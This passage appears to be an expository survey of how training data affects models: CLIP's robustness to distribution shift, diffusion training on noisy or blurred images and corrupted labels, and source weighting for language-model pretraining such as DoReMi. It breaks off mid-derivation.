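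To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a horse", and picks the class whose text best matches the image. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it uses no labeled examples from the task. The table compares zero-shot CLIP with Noisy Student, a strong earlier classifier that learned from ImageNet and 300 million other images. ImageNetV2 is a new test set collected in the same way as ImageNet's, and ObjectNet shows objects from odd angles or in unusual places. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings.

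| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 88.3 | 80.2 | 74.7 | 47.6 | 68.5 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 72.3 |
| CLIP, new last layer trained on ImageNet | 85.4 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 57.4 | 66.2 |

Zero-shot CLIP was 12 points behind on ImageNet but ahead on renditions, sketches and ObjectNet. (ImageNet-R and ObjectNet cover only some of ImageNet's classes, so their figures are comparable only within a column.) Training a new last layer on ImageNet raised accuracy there by 9.2 points but lowered it on the other three sets by 2.8 to 4.7 points when both versions used the same class names. Kirichenko and colleagues' new last layer had the opposite effect on Waterbirds because they trained it on balanced groups, whereas CLIP's was trained on ImageNet's narrower mix of images.

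### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on its variants too, so higher accuracy on shifted data doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

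They therefore measured effective robustness, which is the accuracy on shifted data beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\left(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\right)$$

To find β, they plotted the two accuracies of 78 standard ImageNet models against each other on a log-odds scale and fitted a line. For ImageNetV2, the line fits almost perfectly. Standard models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, so the line predicts roughly 64% for a model with CLIP's 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP reached 70.1%, an effective robustness of about 6 points.

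Before CLIP, few methods had much effect on this measure. The main exception among the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested was training on larger and more varied datasets, but this did not help consistently. Of two models that used the same 300 million images from Google, one was 1.1 points above the line and the other was 0.2 points below it.

Effective robustness can also be misleading, because a method can raise it just by making a model worse. For example, a classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy under distribution shift.

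### Testing five possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in the size of its training set, the mix of images in it, the use of language in training, the text prompts at test time and the contrastive loss. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined each of these differences in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

To isolate the effect of language, they needed images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images. In 94% of cases, this text contains the name of the class. They trained CLIP on the captions, and classifiers with the same kind of image network on the labels. With all the images, the classifier reached 48.7% on ImageNet and CLIP only 31.5%. A fair test of robustness needs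 models with similar ImageNet accuracy, so the table compares CLIP with classifiers that trained on fewer images:

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions for all the images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels for 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

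CLIP did somewhat better than the classifiers on ObjectNet and somewhat worse on sketches, with no clear advantage overall. Starting training with the original CLIP's text network, which had learned from 400 million captions, raised ImageNet accuracy to as much as 38.3% but added no effective robustness.

Cleaner captions had a similar effect. When Fang and colleagues replaced the real captions with "A photo of a" followed by the class name, accuracy rose from 31.5% to 50.5%, but the model was no more robust than expected from its accuracy. By contrast, cleaning the data by keeping only pairs with English captions discarded a fifth of the images and lowered accuracy to 26.5%.

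Fang and colleagues then switched to images from YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr photographs. CLIP models trained on this set do have effective robustness. To test whether the captions were responsible, they first trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning. Then they searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave them labels for 1.7 million images, and trained an ordinary classifier on these labeled images.

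This classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted data, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the captions. One of the classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs was more accurate on ImageNet (41.2%) but averaged only 17.0% on the four shifted sets in the table. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in design, but it agrees with the researchers' finding that models trained on YFCC are consistently more robust than those trained on ImageNet.

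The loss and the prompts had little effect on robustness. Three contrastive methods trained on ImageNet produced little or no effective robustness. Accuracy varied considerably across more than a hundred combinations of prompts and class names, but every prompt that made CLIP more robust also made it less accurate. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect. To assess the effect of training set size, Fang and colleagues relied mainly on earlier studies, in which training on a random part of a dataset lowered accuracy but left the model on the same line.

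The remaining explanation for CLIP's robustness is its training distribution. The case for it rests partly on ruling out other explanations, and these datasets are much smaller than CLIP's, so language may still contribute at larger scales. Captions also help indirectly, because they let developers use varied images from the web without paying people to label them.

### Why more sources are not always better

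Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested whether combining more data sources makes a model more robust. They used image-caption pairs from six sources, with between 5 and 15 million from each. Stock photographs from Shutterstock gave the most robustness on sketches, while pictures from Reddit gave the most on ObjectNet. On a plot of ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the models from all six sources fell on the same line.

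Nguyen and colleagues also trained CLIP on a mix of 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, a large collection of captioned images from web pages. Its effective robustness was between that of models trained on each source alone, so mixing did not combine the sources' strengths. The result was the same when they used all 30 million pairs.

They explain this with a simple model of two classes. In each source, a direction θ separates the classes, and training on a mixture produces a weighted average of the sources' directions. If we convert accuracies with the inverse of the normal distribution function, the line that relates shifted to standard accuracy has the slope

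$$\frac{\cos(\theta_{\text{shifted}},\theta)\;r_{\text{shifted}}}{\cos(\theta_{\text{standard}},\theta)\;r_{\text{standard}}}$$

where r is the signal-to-noise ratio of each test set. Suppose that the standard test set has a direction of 0° and the shifted one 40°, and that the shifted set's signal-to-noise ratio is 0.8 times the standard one. A source at 10° then gives a slope of 0.70, a source at 30° gives 0.91, and an equal mixture at 20° gives 0.80. If all three models have 84% accuracy on the standard test, they have about 76%, 82% and 79% on the shifted one.

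This result concerns effective robustness, and more data can still raise accuracy on every test. A mixture may also suit a developer who expects several kinds of shift, since the best source for sketches was not the best for odd angles. She can estimate a mixture's effective robustness without training on it, because Nguyen and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of models trained on the separate sources gave nearly the same line as training on the mixture.

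### Generalization or wider coverage

CLIP may do well on sketches because its training data contained nearly identical ones. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch test images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches that had nothing similar in LAION, and up to 69% of those that had duplicates there.

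To test this explanation, they added ImageNet's training set to 200 million LAION images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the sketch, which removed 8.3 million images. When they retrained CLIP on the remaining data, its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Standard ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy as the retrained CLIP would reach about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so it still had an effective robustness of about 31 points.

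Near-copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that, for a test sketch of a dog, they deleted similar sketches of dogs and left sketches of other animals and objects. CLIP could have learned what sketches look like from the remaining sketches, and what dogs look like from photographs.

A stricter test removes the style from the training data altogether. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) describes a later 2024 study, also led by Mayilvahanan, that retrained CLIP only on natural images. The retrained model's accuracy on shifted data fell to about that of models trained on ImageNet alone. Such tests depend on how researchers define a style, since a photograph may show a tattoo or a drawing on a mug.

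*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) used four training sets with more controlled styles. The first had almost only natural images, and the second had many styles but not the test style. The other two included the test style for only some classes, along with either natural images or many other styles. Models trained on many styles did better than those trained on natural images or fewer styles. Style variety therefore helps CLIP handle classes it has not seen in a given style, but this is easier to explain as recombining familiar parts than as recognizing something wholly new.

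Recombination has limits too. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on real images with combinations of objects that were absent from its training data, and found that the frequency of the separate objects predicted how well it did. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) instead measured how often two concepts occur together, relative to chance:

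$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose that 40,000 of 400 million captions mention otters and 4 million mention bicycles. If the mentions were independent, about 400 captions would mention both. If only 40 do, the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log(40/400), or −2.3. On synthetic images of such pairs, CLIP's accuracy correlated with PMI at 0.99, and the gap in accuracy was 18%. CLIP can therefore recognize an otter on a bicycle without having seen one, but it is more likely to fail than with an otter in a river.

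### Concept frequency

Coverage also depends on the number of examples. Radford and colleagues trained one CLIP model on YFCC and another on an equally large sample of their own data. The two had almost the same average zero-shot accuracy across many tasks (29.6% and 30.0%), but the YFCC model was much better at identifying flower species (48.6% against 21.7%) and worse at identifying car models (3.8% against 10.9%). The researchers suspect these differences reflect what each dataset contains, since YFCC comes from Flickr, where flowers are a common subject.

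Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured this link for 4,029 concepts, such as goldfish and abbeys, in five datasets. They counted an image only if its caption contained the concept and a separate image-tagging model also detected it, because captions and images often disagreed. For 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text, average performance followed roughly the same pattern:

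$$\text{performance}\approx a+b\,\log_{10}(\text{number of images})$$

If CLIP recognizes a concept with 1,000 training images 40% of the time and one with 10,000 images 50% of the time, this line predicts that reaching 60% takes 100,000 images. The first ten-point gain takes 9,000 more images and the second takes 90,000. One possible reason, suggested by Feldman's theory, is that as photographs of goldfish accumulate, new ones are increasingly of kinds the dataset already contains.

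The pattern remained when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets, and when they used entirely synthetic data. All the models did much worse on Let It Wag!, a new test set of rare concepts, than on ordinary tests. For real data, however, the pattern comes from comparing different concepts. Rare concepts may also be harder, like bird species that only experts can tell apart, and then collecting more images would help less than the pattern predicts.

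CLIP can do poorly on concepts that are common in images but rarely mentioned in captions. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) grouped concepts into categories such as texture, weather and camera angle, and found that CLIP generally did better on the categories that captions mention more often. Every photograph has a camera angle, for example, but few captions describe it. Captions that describe such concepts explicitly might therefore help in cases where adding more photographs would not.

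### When to change the data

A developer should first check whether the training data cover the kinds of images the model will be used on. She can find the nearest training images for a sample of deployment images and count how often the subjects of that sample appear in the training set. If a style is missing, she needs to collect examples of it, because reweighting the existing data cannot replace them.

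If the examples exist but are rare, someone training a model can sample them more often. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) does this by grouping LAION-400M into clusters and favoring rare concepts. On rare ImageNet classes, its model did better than a baseline that processed twice as many samples in training, and it did almost as well on common ones. This is better evidence for resampling than the correlation between concepts, because the method changed how often the model trained on each concept.

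Discarding data can also make training more efficient. Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept only the 100 million LAION images most similar to six ImageNet-based test sets, and a model trained on them roughly matched one trained on 200 million. Because they selected the images to match the test sets, the efficiency gain may not extend to uses that those sets do not represent.

Both resampling and filtering can confuse rare pairs with wrong ones. LAION excludes every pair whose image and text had a similarity below 0.3 according to the original CLIP. Nguyen and colleagues prove, in a simple two-class model, that filtering with a more robust model improves robustness, but not beyond that of the filter. However, a low score can mean either that the caption is wrong or that it correctly names something CLIP recognizes poorly. Resampling by caption, in contrast, repeats wrong captions that happen to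 contain a rare word. Requiring an image tagger to detect the same thing in the image, as Udandarao and colleagues did, would remove many of these, but taggers may also be less reliable on rare things.

The loss still affects how efficiently a model learns from noisy captions. Radford and colleagues found that matching images with captions was four times as efficient as predicting the captions' words. Changing the loss can also help in fine-tuning, after the model has been pretrained on broad data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* describes a method that trains CLIP's encoders to recognize an image's style while making classification independent of style. This method consistently did better than ordinary fine-tuning, while standard domain-adversarial training did worse.

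## Training diffusion models on degraded images

Filters for web images keep or discard each image as a whole. A blurred photograph of an otter in a river still shows the animal's shape and surroundings, so discarding it loses useful information, but keeping it may teach an image generator to produce blurred otters. Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, allow a compromise because they learn coarse structure and fine detail at different noise levels.

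### How a diffusion model learns

Training takes an image x₀ and adds random noise to every pixel, so that x_σ = x₀ + σz, where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The noise level σ varies from almost zero to so high that nothing of the image remains visible. A network h receives the noisy image and its noise level, and learns to predict the original by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_\sigma,\sigma)-x_0\rVert^2$$

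To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. At high noise levels, only coarse structure survives, so the model's predictions determine the layout and main shapes. At low noise levels, it fills in details such as fur.

### Using a noisy image above its own noise level

Suppose a camera has already added noise of level 0.5 to a photograph. The model cannot learn to remove noise below that level from this photograph, because no cleaner version exists, but the photograph is still useful for training at higher noise levels. Because variances add, a developer can reach level 1 by adding noise of level √(1² − 0.5²), or about 0.87. The result looks exactly like a clean photograph with noise of level 1.

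The clean original is still missing as a training target. Daras, Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis (2024), in *How much is a noisy image worth?*, use a loss that does without it. For an image x_n with its own noise level σ_n, the loss is

$$\left\lVert\frac{\sigma^2-\sigma_n^2}{\sigma^2}\,h(x_\sigma,\sigma)+\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma^2}\,x_\sigma-x_n\right\rVert^2$$

In the example, the two fractions are 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.9 at noise level 1, and the best estimate of its value in the camera's photograph is 0.6. Removing the added noise then lowers the pixel by 0.3. The added noise makes up 75% of the total variance, so the best estimate of the total noise is 0.3/0.75 = 0.4, and the best estimate of the clean pixel is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. This is consistent with the loss, since 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6.

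With enough data, training with this loss gives the same network at these noise levels as training on clean images. The photograph effectively has a data weight of one at noise levels above 0.5 and zero below, where the model has to learn from clean images alone.

### How many noisy images replace a clean one

Daras and colleagues trained more than 80 models this way on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images. Lower is better. The noisy images in the table have a noise level of 0.2:

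| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, clean | 1.99 | 2.40 | 1.41 |
| All images, noisy | 11.93 | 12.97 | 5.32 |
| 10% of the images, clean | 17.30 | 11.92 | 10.57 |
| 10% clean and 90% noisy | 2.81 | 2.75 | 1.68 |

Training on a mixture of clean and noisy images worked far better than training on either part alone. On CIFAR-10, even a mixture with 1% clean images and 99% noisy ones reached an FID of 3.53. This may be partly due to the metric, since Daras and colleagues expect FID to penalize errors in fine texture less than errors in structure, and the model must learn fine texture from the few clean images.

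They also estimated c, the value of a noisy image as a fraction of the value of a clean one. On ImageNet, training on 30% clean and 70% noisy images gave a better FID (1.59) than training on only clean images numbering 70% of the full dataset (1.65), so 0.3 + 0.7c is at least 0.7. A mixture of 10% clean and 90% noisy images did slightly worse (1.68) than the clean images alone, so 0.1 + 0.9c is at most 0.7. One clean image is therefore worth between 1.5 and 1.75 noisy ones. At a noise level of 0.05, the range is 1.125 to 1.17.

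Daras and colleagues report that a clean image is worth 1.5 to 1.75 noisy ones on all three datasets, but their CIFAR-10 results don't fit that range. Training on 10% clean and 90% noisy images gave a worse FID (2.81) than training on 50% clean images alone (2.40), but a better one than training on 30% clean images alone (3.99). By the same calculation, a clean CIFAR-10 image is worth between 2.25 and 4.5 noisy ones.

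The estimate of how much a noisy image is worth relative to a clean one also assumes that at least 10% of the images are clean. By the ImageNet estimate, 1.3 million noisy images would be worth at least 740,000 clean ones. But training on those noisy images alone gave an FID of 5.32, worse than the 4.34 from training on about 390,000 clean images.

A theoretical model helps explain why a few clean images matter so much. In this model, the data are k unknown points that the learner sees only through noise. Daras and colleagues prove that an example with σ times the noise of a clean one is worth 1/σ⁴ of a clean example for finding the low-dimensional space that contains the points, but only 1/σ^(4k−2) for locating the points within that space. With five points and twice the noise, these values are 1/16 and 1/262,144. Noisy data can reveal broad structure but are nearly useless for precise detail.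 These are worst-case rates, and noise reduced the value of examples much less in the image experiments.

### When the defect is blur or compression

Few real images have a known level of random noise as their only defect. In *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, Daras, Klivans and colleagues (2025) extend the method to defects that nobody has described mathematically. They add noise to a degraded image until the noise hides the defect, then treat the result as a clean image with that much noise added.

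This works well for blur because fine detail in natural images is much weaker than coarse structure, so added noise hides it first. Once the noise is strong enough to hide an otter's fur in a sharp image, it no longer matters that the fur is missing from a blurred one.

Daras and colleagues prove that noise brings any two distributions P and Q closer together. If no two images are further apart than D, then

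$$d(P_\sigma,Q_\sigma)\le\frac{D}{2\sigma}\,d(P,Q)$$

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The bound is too loose to set a threshold. For CIFAR-10 images with pixel values from −1 to 1, D is about 111, so the bound guarantees nothing until σ exceeds 55. The thresholds they used in practice were below 3.

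The threshold comes from a classifier trained to distinguish clean images from degraded ones after the same level of noise is added to both. At low noise, the classifier easily recognizes blur. As the noise rises, the probability it assigns to a blurred image being clean approaches 0.5, which is no better than chance. The threshold is the lowest noise level at which this probability exceeds a value just under 0.5, such as 0.45. For one set of blurred CIFAR-10 images, the average probability crossed 0.45 at a noise level of 1.64. Each image can also have its own threshold, so a slightly blurred image can be used for training at more noise levels than a badly blurred one.

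Including degraded images reduces the sampling error that comes from having few examples, but it adds a bias because noise never makes the distributions of clean and degraded images identical. With ten times as many images, the main part of the sampling error falls by a factor of about three. The bias shrinks as noise increases, so degraded images are most likely to help at high noise levels.

The table shows the FID on CIFAR-10 when 10% of the images were clean and the rest blurred. The blur is the standard deviation of the blurring filter:

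| Blur | Average threshold | Only clean images | All images, treated as clean | One threshold | Threshold per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 8.79 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.44 |
| 0.8 | 1.93 | 8.79 | 28.26 | 6.66 | 6.00 |
| 1.0 | 2.84 | 8.79 | 45.32 | 6.95 | 6.16 |

With slight blur, filtering was the worst choice, and ignoring the blur did almost no harm. With heavy blur, ignoring it gave very poor results, and filtering worked much better. Ambient Omni did best in all three cases. It also helped with JPEG compression, where the FID ranged from 4.72 for the mildest compression to 6.67 for the strongest.

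These results used a classifier trained on equal numbers of clean and blurred images, and a developer with few clean images may not be able to train such a good one. At a blur of 0.6, using a classifier trained on the same unbalanced data as the diffusion model instead raised the FID from 5.34 to 6.04, which is still better than filtering.

The method is much less useful for defects in coarse structure, such as fog, low contrast, shifted colors or large missing areas. Hiding these defects requires so much noise that little else in the image remains, and in the extreme case the method amounts to filtering out the degraded images.

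This approach should make mistakes about rare images less harmful, however. If the classifier mistakes a sharp photograph of an unusual animal for a degraded one, the model can't learn fine detail from that photograph but can still learn the animal's shape. A filter that made the same mistake would remove the photograph from the training data altogether.

### Crops at low noise

Below the noise threshold, the model would have only the clean images to learn from, so Ambient Omni adds images of other subjects. Removing a little noise from a patch of fur requires only the surrounding pixels, and a cat's fur can look much like a dog's. At low noise levels, images of cats can therefore help a model learn to generate dogs.

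Daras and colleagues first measured how large a crop a trained model needs at each noise level to remove noise almost as well as it does with the whole image. Higher noise levels require larger crops. They then trained a second classifier to distinguish crops of dogs from crops of cats. A cat image is usable up to the noise level at which the required crop is large enough for the classifier to tell that it shows a cat.

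A model trained on 10% of a dataset of about 5,200 dog images had an FID of 12.08. Adding cat images with thresholds from the classifier lowered it to 8.92. A fixed threshold of 0.1 for all cat images gave 9.85, and 0.2 gave 11.14. Even adding abstract computer-generated patterns lowered the FID to 10.98. Adding dog images to the training data for cats lowered the FID only from 5.20 to 5.11.

Neither kind of extra data is usable at intermediate noise levels. Suppose a developer has 500 sharp images of dogs, 4,700 blurred images of dogs that are usable above a noise level of 2, and 5,600 images of cats that are usable below 0.1. She can train on 6,100 images at a level of 0.05 and 5,200 at a level of 3, but only the 500 sharp dog images at a level of 1. At that level, the noise is too weak to hide the blur, and the crop needed for denoising is large enough to distinguish cats from dogs.

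### Quality and diversity on larger datasets

ImageNet has no list of degraded images, so Daras and colleagues scored its images with CLIP-IQA, which uses CLIP to rate image quality. They treated the top 10% as high quality. Their largest model had a lower FID against test images than a strong existing model trained on all images equally (2.53 versus 2.73). Against training images, the two models' FIDs were nearly the same (1.80 versus 1.81). The new model's images also scored higher on CLIP-IQA in 52% of comparisons, but this is weak evidence because they had used the same measure to select the high-quality training images.

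The gain was larger for a text-to-image model trained on four datasets. One of these, DiffusionDB, contains 10.7 million images generated by an outdated diffusion model. Daras and colleagues trained on these images only at noise levels above 2, a threshold they chose by hand. This lowered the FID on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, from 12.37 to 10.61.

The researchers also tried the common method of training on all the images and then fine-tuning on the highest-quality ones. The fine-tuned model had a slightly better FID than Ambient Omni, at 10.27, but its images were less varied, scoring 3.22 on a measure of diversity for DiffusionDB prompts, compared with 3.65 for Ambient Omni. Which method is better depends on whether the developer values variety more than closeness to COCO photographs.

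### Slightly wrong labels in diffusion training

Most image generators also receive a class label or caption that specifies what to generate. In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) deliberately replaced 2.5% to 20% of ImageNet's class labels with random ones, and swapped captions between images in CC3M, a set of captioned web images. They trained more than 50 models in all.

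Models trained on data with up to about 7.5% wrong labels or captions generated better and more varied images than models trained on the original data. With more errors, nearly all measures got worse, though some stayed better than with no added errors. The benefit also appeared with errors that were less random, such as captions that GPT-4 had altered, and it persisted after fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues suggest that slight corruption keeps a model from reproducing its training images too closely. They analyze a simple case in which each class is a Gaussian distribution and the corruption is random noise of size γ added to the numbers that represent the label. A model trained on n examples of a class tends to learn those examples instead of the whole distribution. The noise spreads out the model's outputs, which brings them closer to the true distribution if γ is at most on the order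 of 1/√n. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 images per class, so 1/√n is about 0.03.

The guaranteed gain is proportional to γ²/n, so at the largest allowed γ, a class with ten times as many images gets a hundredth of the gain. The proof assumes a very simple denoiser, and it covers noise in the label's representation rather than incorrect labels.

The experiments also don't mean that developers should leave label errors in place. Chen and colleagues added most of their errors at random, while real annotators tend to confuse similar things. ImageNet's classes are also nearly equal in size. In a long-tailed dataset, random relabeling could fill the rare classes with wrong images, as symmetric noise does in the long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100. An average measure such as FID might not reveal the harm.

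A safer way to get the benefit is to keep the labels unchanged and add a little random noise to their numerical representation at each training step. Chen and colleagues found that this lowered the FID of one ImageNet model from 9.44 to 6.91 and of another from 6.76 to 5.51.

### Refining the dataset and extending the method to text and proteins

*Ambient Dataloops* (Rodriguez-Munoz, Daspit et al., 2026) uses the trained model to improve its own training data. If an image is usable only above a noise level of 2, the model removes enough noise to bring it down to level 1, and the next round of training uses it at noise levels above 1. A further round starts again from the original noisy image and brings it down to 0.5. The paper reports better results than earlier methods for images and for designing new proteins.

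The process adds no information about the world, but Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues argue that it helps by making the existing information easier to learn. Training a model on its own output can make its errors grow with each round. The researchers reduce this risk by removing only part of the noise and still treating the result as noisy, but too many rounds can make the model worse. Rare images may be most at risk, since a model that has seen few otters could restore a blurred otter with the features of a more common animal. The extra rounds also take a lot of computing power, so the method suits developers who have enough of it but lack data.

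*Noise-Robust Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) applies related ideas to flow matching, another way of training image generators, and *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) applies them to robots that learn from flawed demonstrations.

The rule about high noise levels fails for text. Diffusion models for text usually hide words instead of adding noise to pixels, and a single visible word such as "theorem" can reveal what kind of text it came from. *Ambient Discrete Diffusion* (Kleutgens, Tec and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses related texts only at low noise levels, where most words are visible. Those words identify the kind of text being completed, and the model can learn grammar and spelling from both the related and the target texts.

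Their threshold also comes from a classifier, but here the classifier must succeed. Let λ be the share of related texts in training below the threshold, and C the average probability that the classifier wrongly gives to the target when it sees a related text at the threshold. In an ideal model, the share of generated texts of the wrong kind is

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,C$$

With λ = 0.9 and C = 0.001, this is 0.9%. The best threshold was between 70% and 90% of the maximum noise level for most pairs of text sources, but 20% for patents and news, where the method did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

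Kleutgens and colleagues also tested the method on peroxiredoxins, a family of antioxidant enzymes for which they had only 197 training examples. They fine-tuned an existing protein model and counted how many generated sequences belonged to the family, were predicted to fold and differed enough from the training examples:

| Training | In the family | New | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
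| Fine-tuning on the 197 examples | 51.8% | 99.0% | 35.8% |
| Adding other proteins at all noise levels | 36.2% | 98.7% | 32.9% |
| Adding other proteins at low noise levels only | 79.8% | 89.8% | 63.3% |
| Real peroxiredoxins kept out of training | 94.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |

The other proteins helped only when their use was limited according to the noise level. All three tests were computer predictions or comparisons, so the generated proteins might still fail to fold or work in a laboratory.

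## Weighting the sources of language-model pretraining text

Kleutgens and colleagues mixed a small set of proteins with a much larger one, whereas developers of language models mix many sources. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The Pile, a public 800-gigabyte dataset, takes its text from 22 sources, including web pages, Wikipedia, computer code and medical articles.

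The sources differ greatly in size and quality, so someone has to decide how much of each to use. If source k gets the weight w_k, the training distribution is

$$P_w(x)=\sum_k w_k\,P_k(x)$$

where P_k picks a text at random from source k and the weights sum to one. The weights also determine how often the model sees the same text. In a training run of 100 billion tokens, a source with 1 billion tokens and a weight of 5% appears five times over.

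Finding the best weights exactly would take a full training run for every candidate mix. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a 2026 survey, treats most published methods as ways to approximate this search. The makers of the Pile chose their weights by judgment, while the developers of GLaM, a Google language model, tuned theirs on the tasks they wanted the model to do well.

### How DoReMi sets the weights

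Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, replaced the search with two small training runs. First they trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on the Pile's default mix. Then they trained a proxy model of the same size with Group DRO, treating each source as a group. Group DRO normally raises the weight of groups with a high loss, but here the update uses the excess loss of each source:

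$$\lambda_i=\text{average over tokens in source }i\text{ of }\max(\ell_{\text{proxy}}-\ell_{\text{ref}},\,0)$$

They averaged the weights over the whole run, discarded the proxy model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on text sampled with the averaged weights. The two small runs together took 8% as much computation as the large one.

Two sources show why the reference model matters. One consists of web pages that an encoding error has turned into gibberish, and the other of philosophy papers, which are hard but learnable. With invented losses, equal starting weights and a step size of 1:

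| | Gibberish | Philosophy papers |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy model's loss per token | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Reference model's loss per token | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| Excess loss | 0 | 1.5 |
| Weight after one step, using the proxy's loss | 99% | 1% |
| Weight after one step, using the excess loss | 18% | 82% |

Gibberish has zero excess loss because neither model can predict it. Very easy text, such as repeated boilerplate, has little excess loss because both models predict it well. In a test with 280-million-parameter models, Xie and colleagues also tried using only the proxy's loss or only the reference model's. Both gave lower average accuracy than using the difference between the two losses.

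Setting negative differences to zero, which the Group DRO update requires, makes the method less reliable. If the proxy's loss is 1 higher than the reference model's on half of the gibberish tokens and 1 lower on the other half, the average difference is zero, but the computed excess loss is 0.5. A source can therefore gain some weight even when the two models differ on it only at random.

### Results on the Pile and later tests

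DoReMi changed the Pile's weights drastically:

| Source | Default weight | DoReMi weight |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages (Pile-CC) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Philosophy papers | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Questions and answers (StackExchange) | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Medical articles (PubMed Central) | 10.7% | 0.5% |

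The large model's average accuracy on five language tasks rose by 6.5 points, and it reached the default mix's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. It also predicted text from all 22 sources better, including those it had seen much less of. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples from the most and least predictable sources, and that training on more text from the other sources also improves its predictions on those two groups.

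However, the weights depend on the small models as well as the data. With a 1-billion-parameter proxy model, DoReMi gave the most additional weight to a different collection of web pages, and the large model improved less. On the GLaM dataset, the first round of DoReMi did no better than equal weights. A second round, which used a reference model trained with the first round's weights, performed as well as the weights that GLaM's developers had tuned on the test tasks.

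Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, retested DoReMi and three other methods on six combinations of sources, using models with 160 million parameters. None of the four methods consistently beat equal weights, and some had perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) up to 6.9 points worse. The paper's own method, Aioli, beat equal weights on all six combinations, but only by 0.27 points on average.

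They trace DoReMi's problem to the assumption in its update that training on a source lowers the loss only on that source. In practice, training on code may also help a model answer programming questions. The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, because Xie and colleagues compared DoReMi with the Pile's default weights and used much larger final models. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) adds that DoReMi's weights can swing widely during training, so reaching a stable mix may take a large part of the pretraining data.

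### Selecting single examples by reducible loss

DoReMi's excess loss builds on a method for choosing single examples. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, asked which example would most reduce a model's loss on a holdout set, meaning data set aside from training. Let D be the data the model has trained on so far and H the holdout set, with inputs X_H and labels Y_H. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of the holdout labels after training on an example (x, y) is

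$$\log p(Y_H\mid X_H,D)+\log p(y\mid x,D,H)-\log p(y\mid x,D)$$

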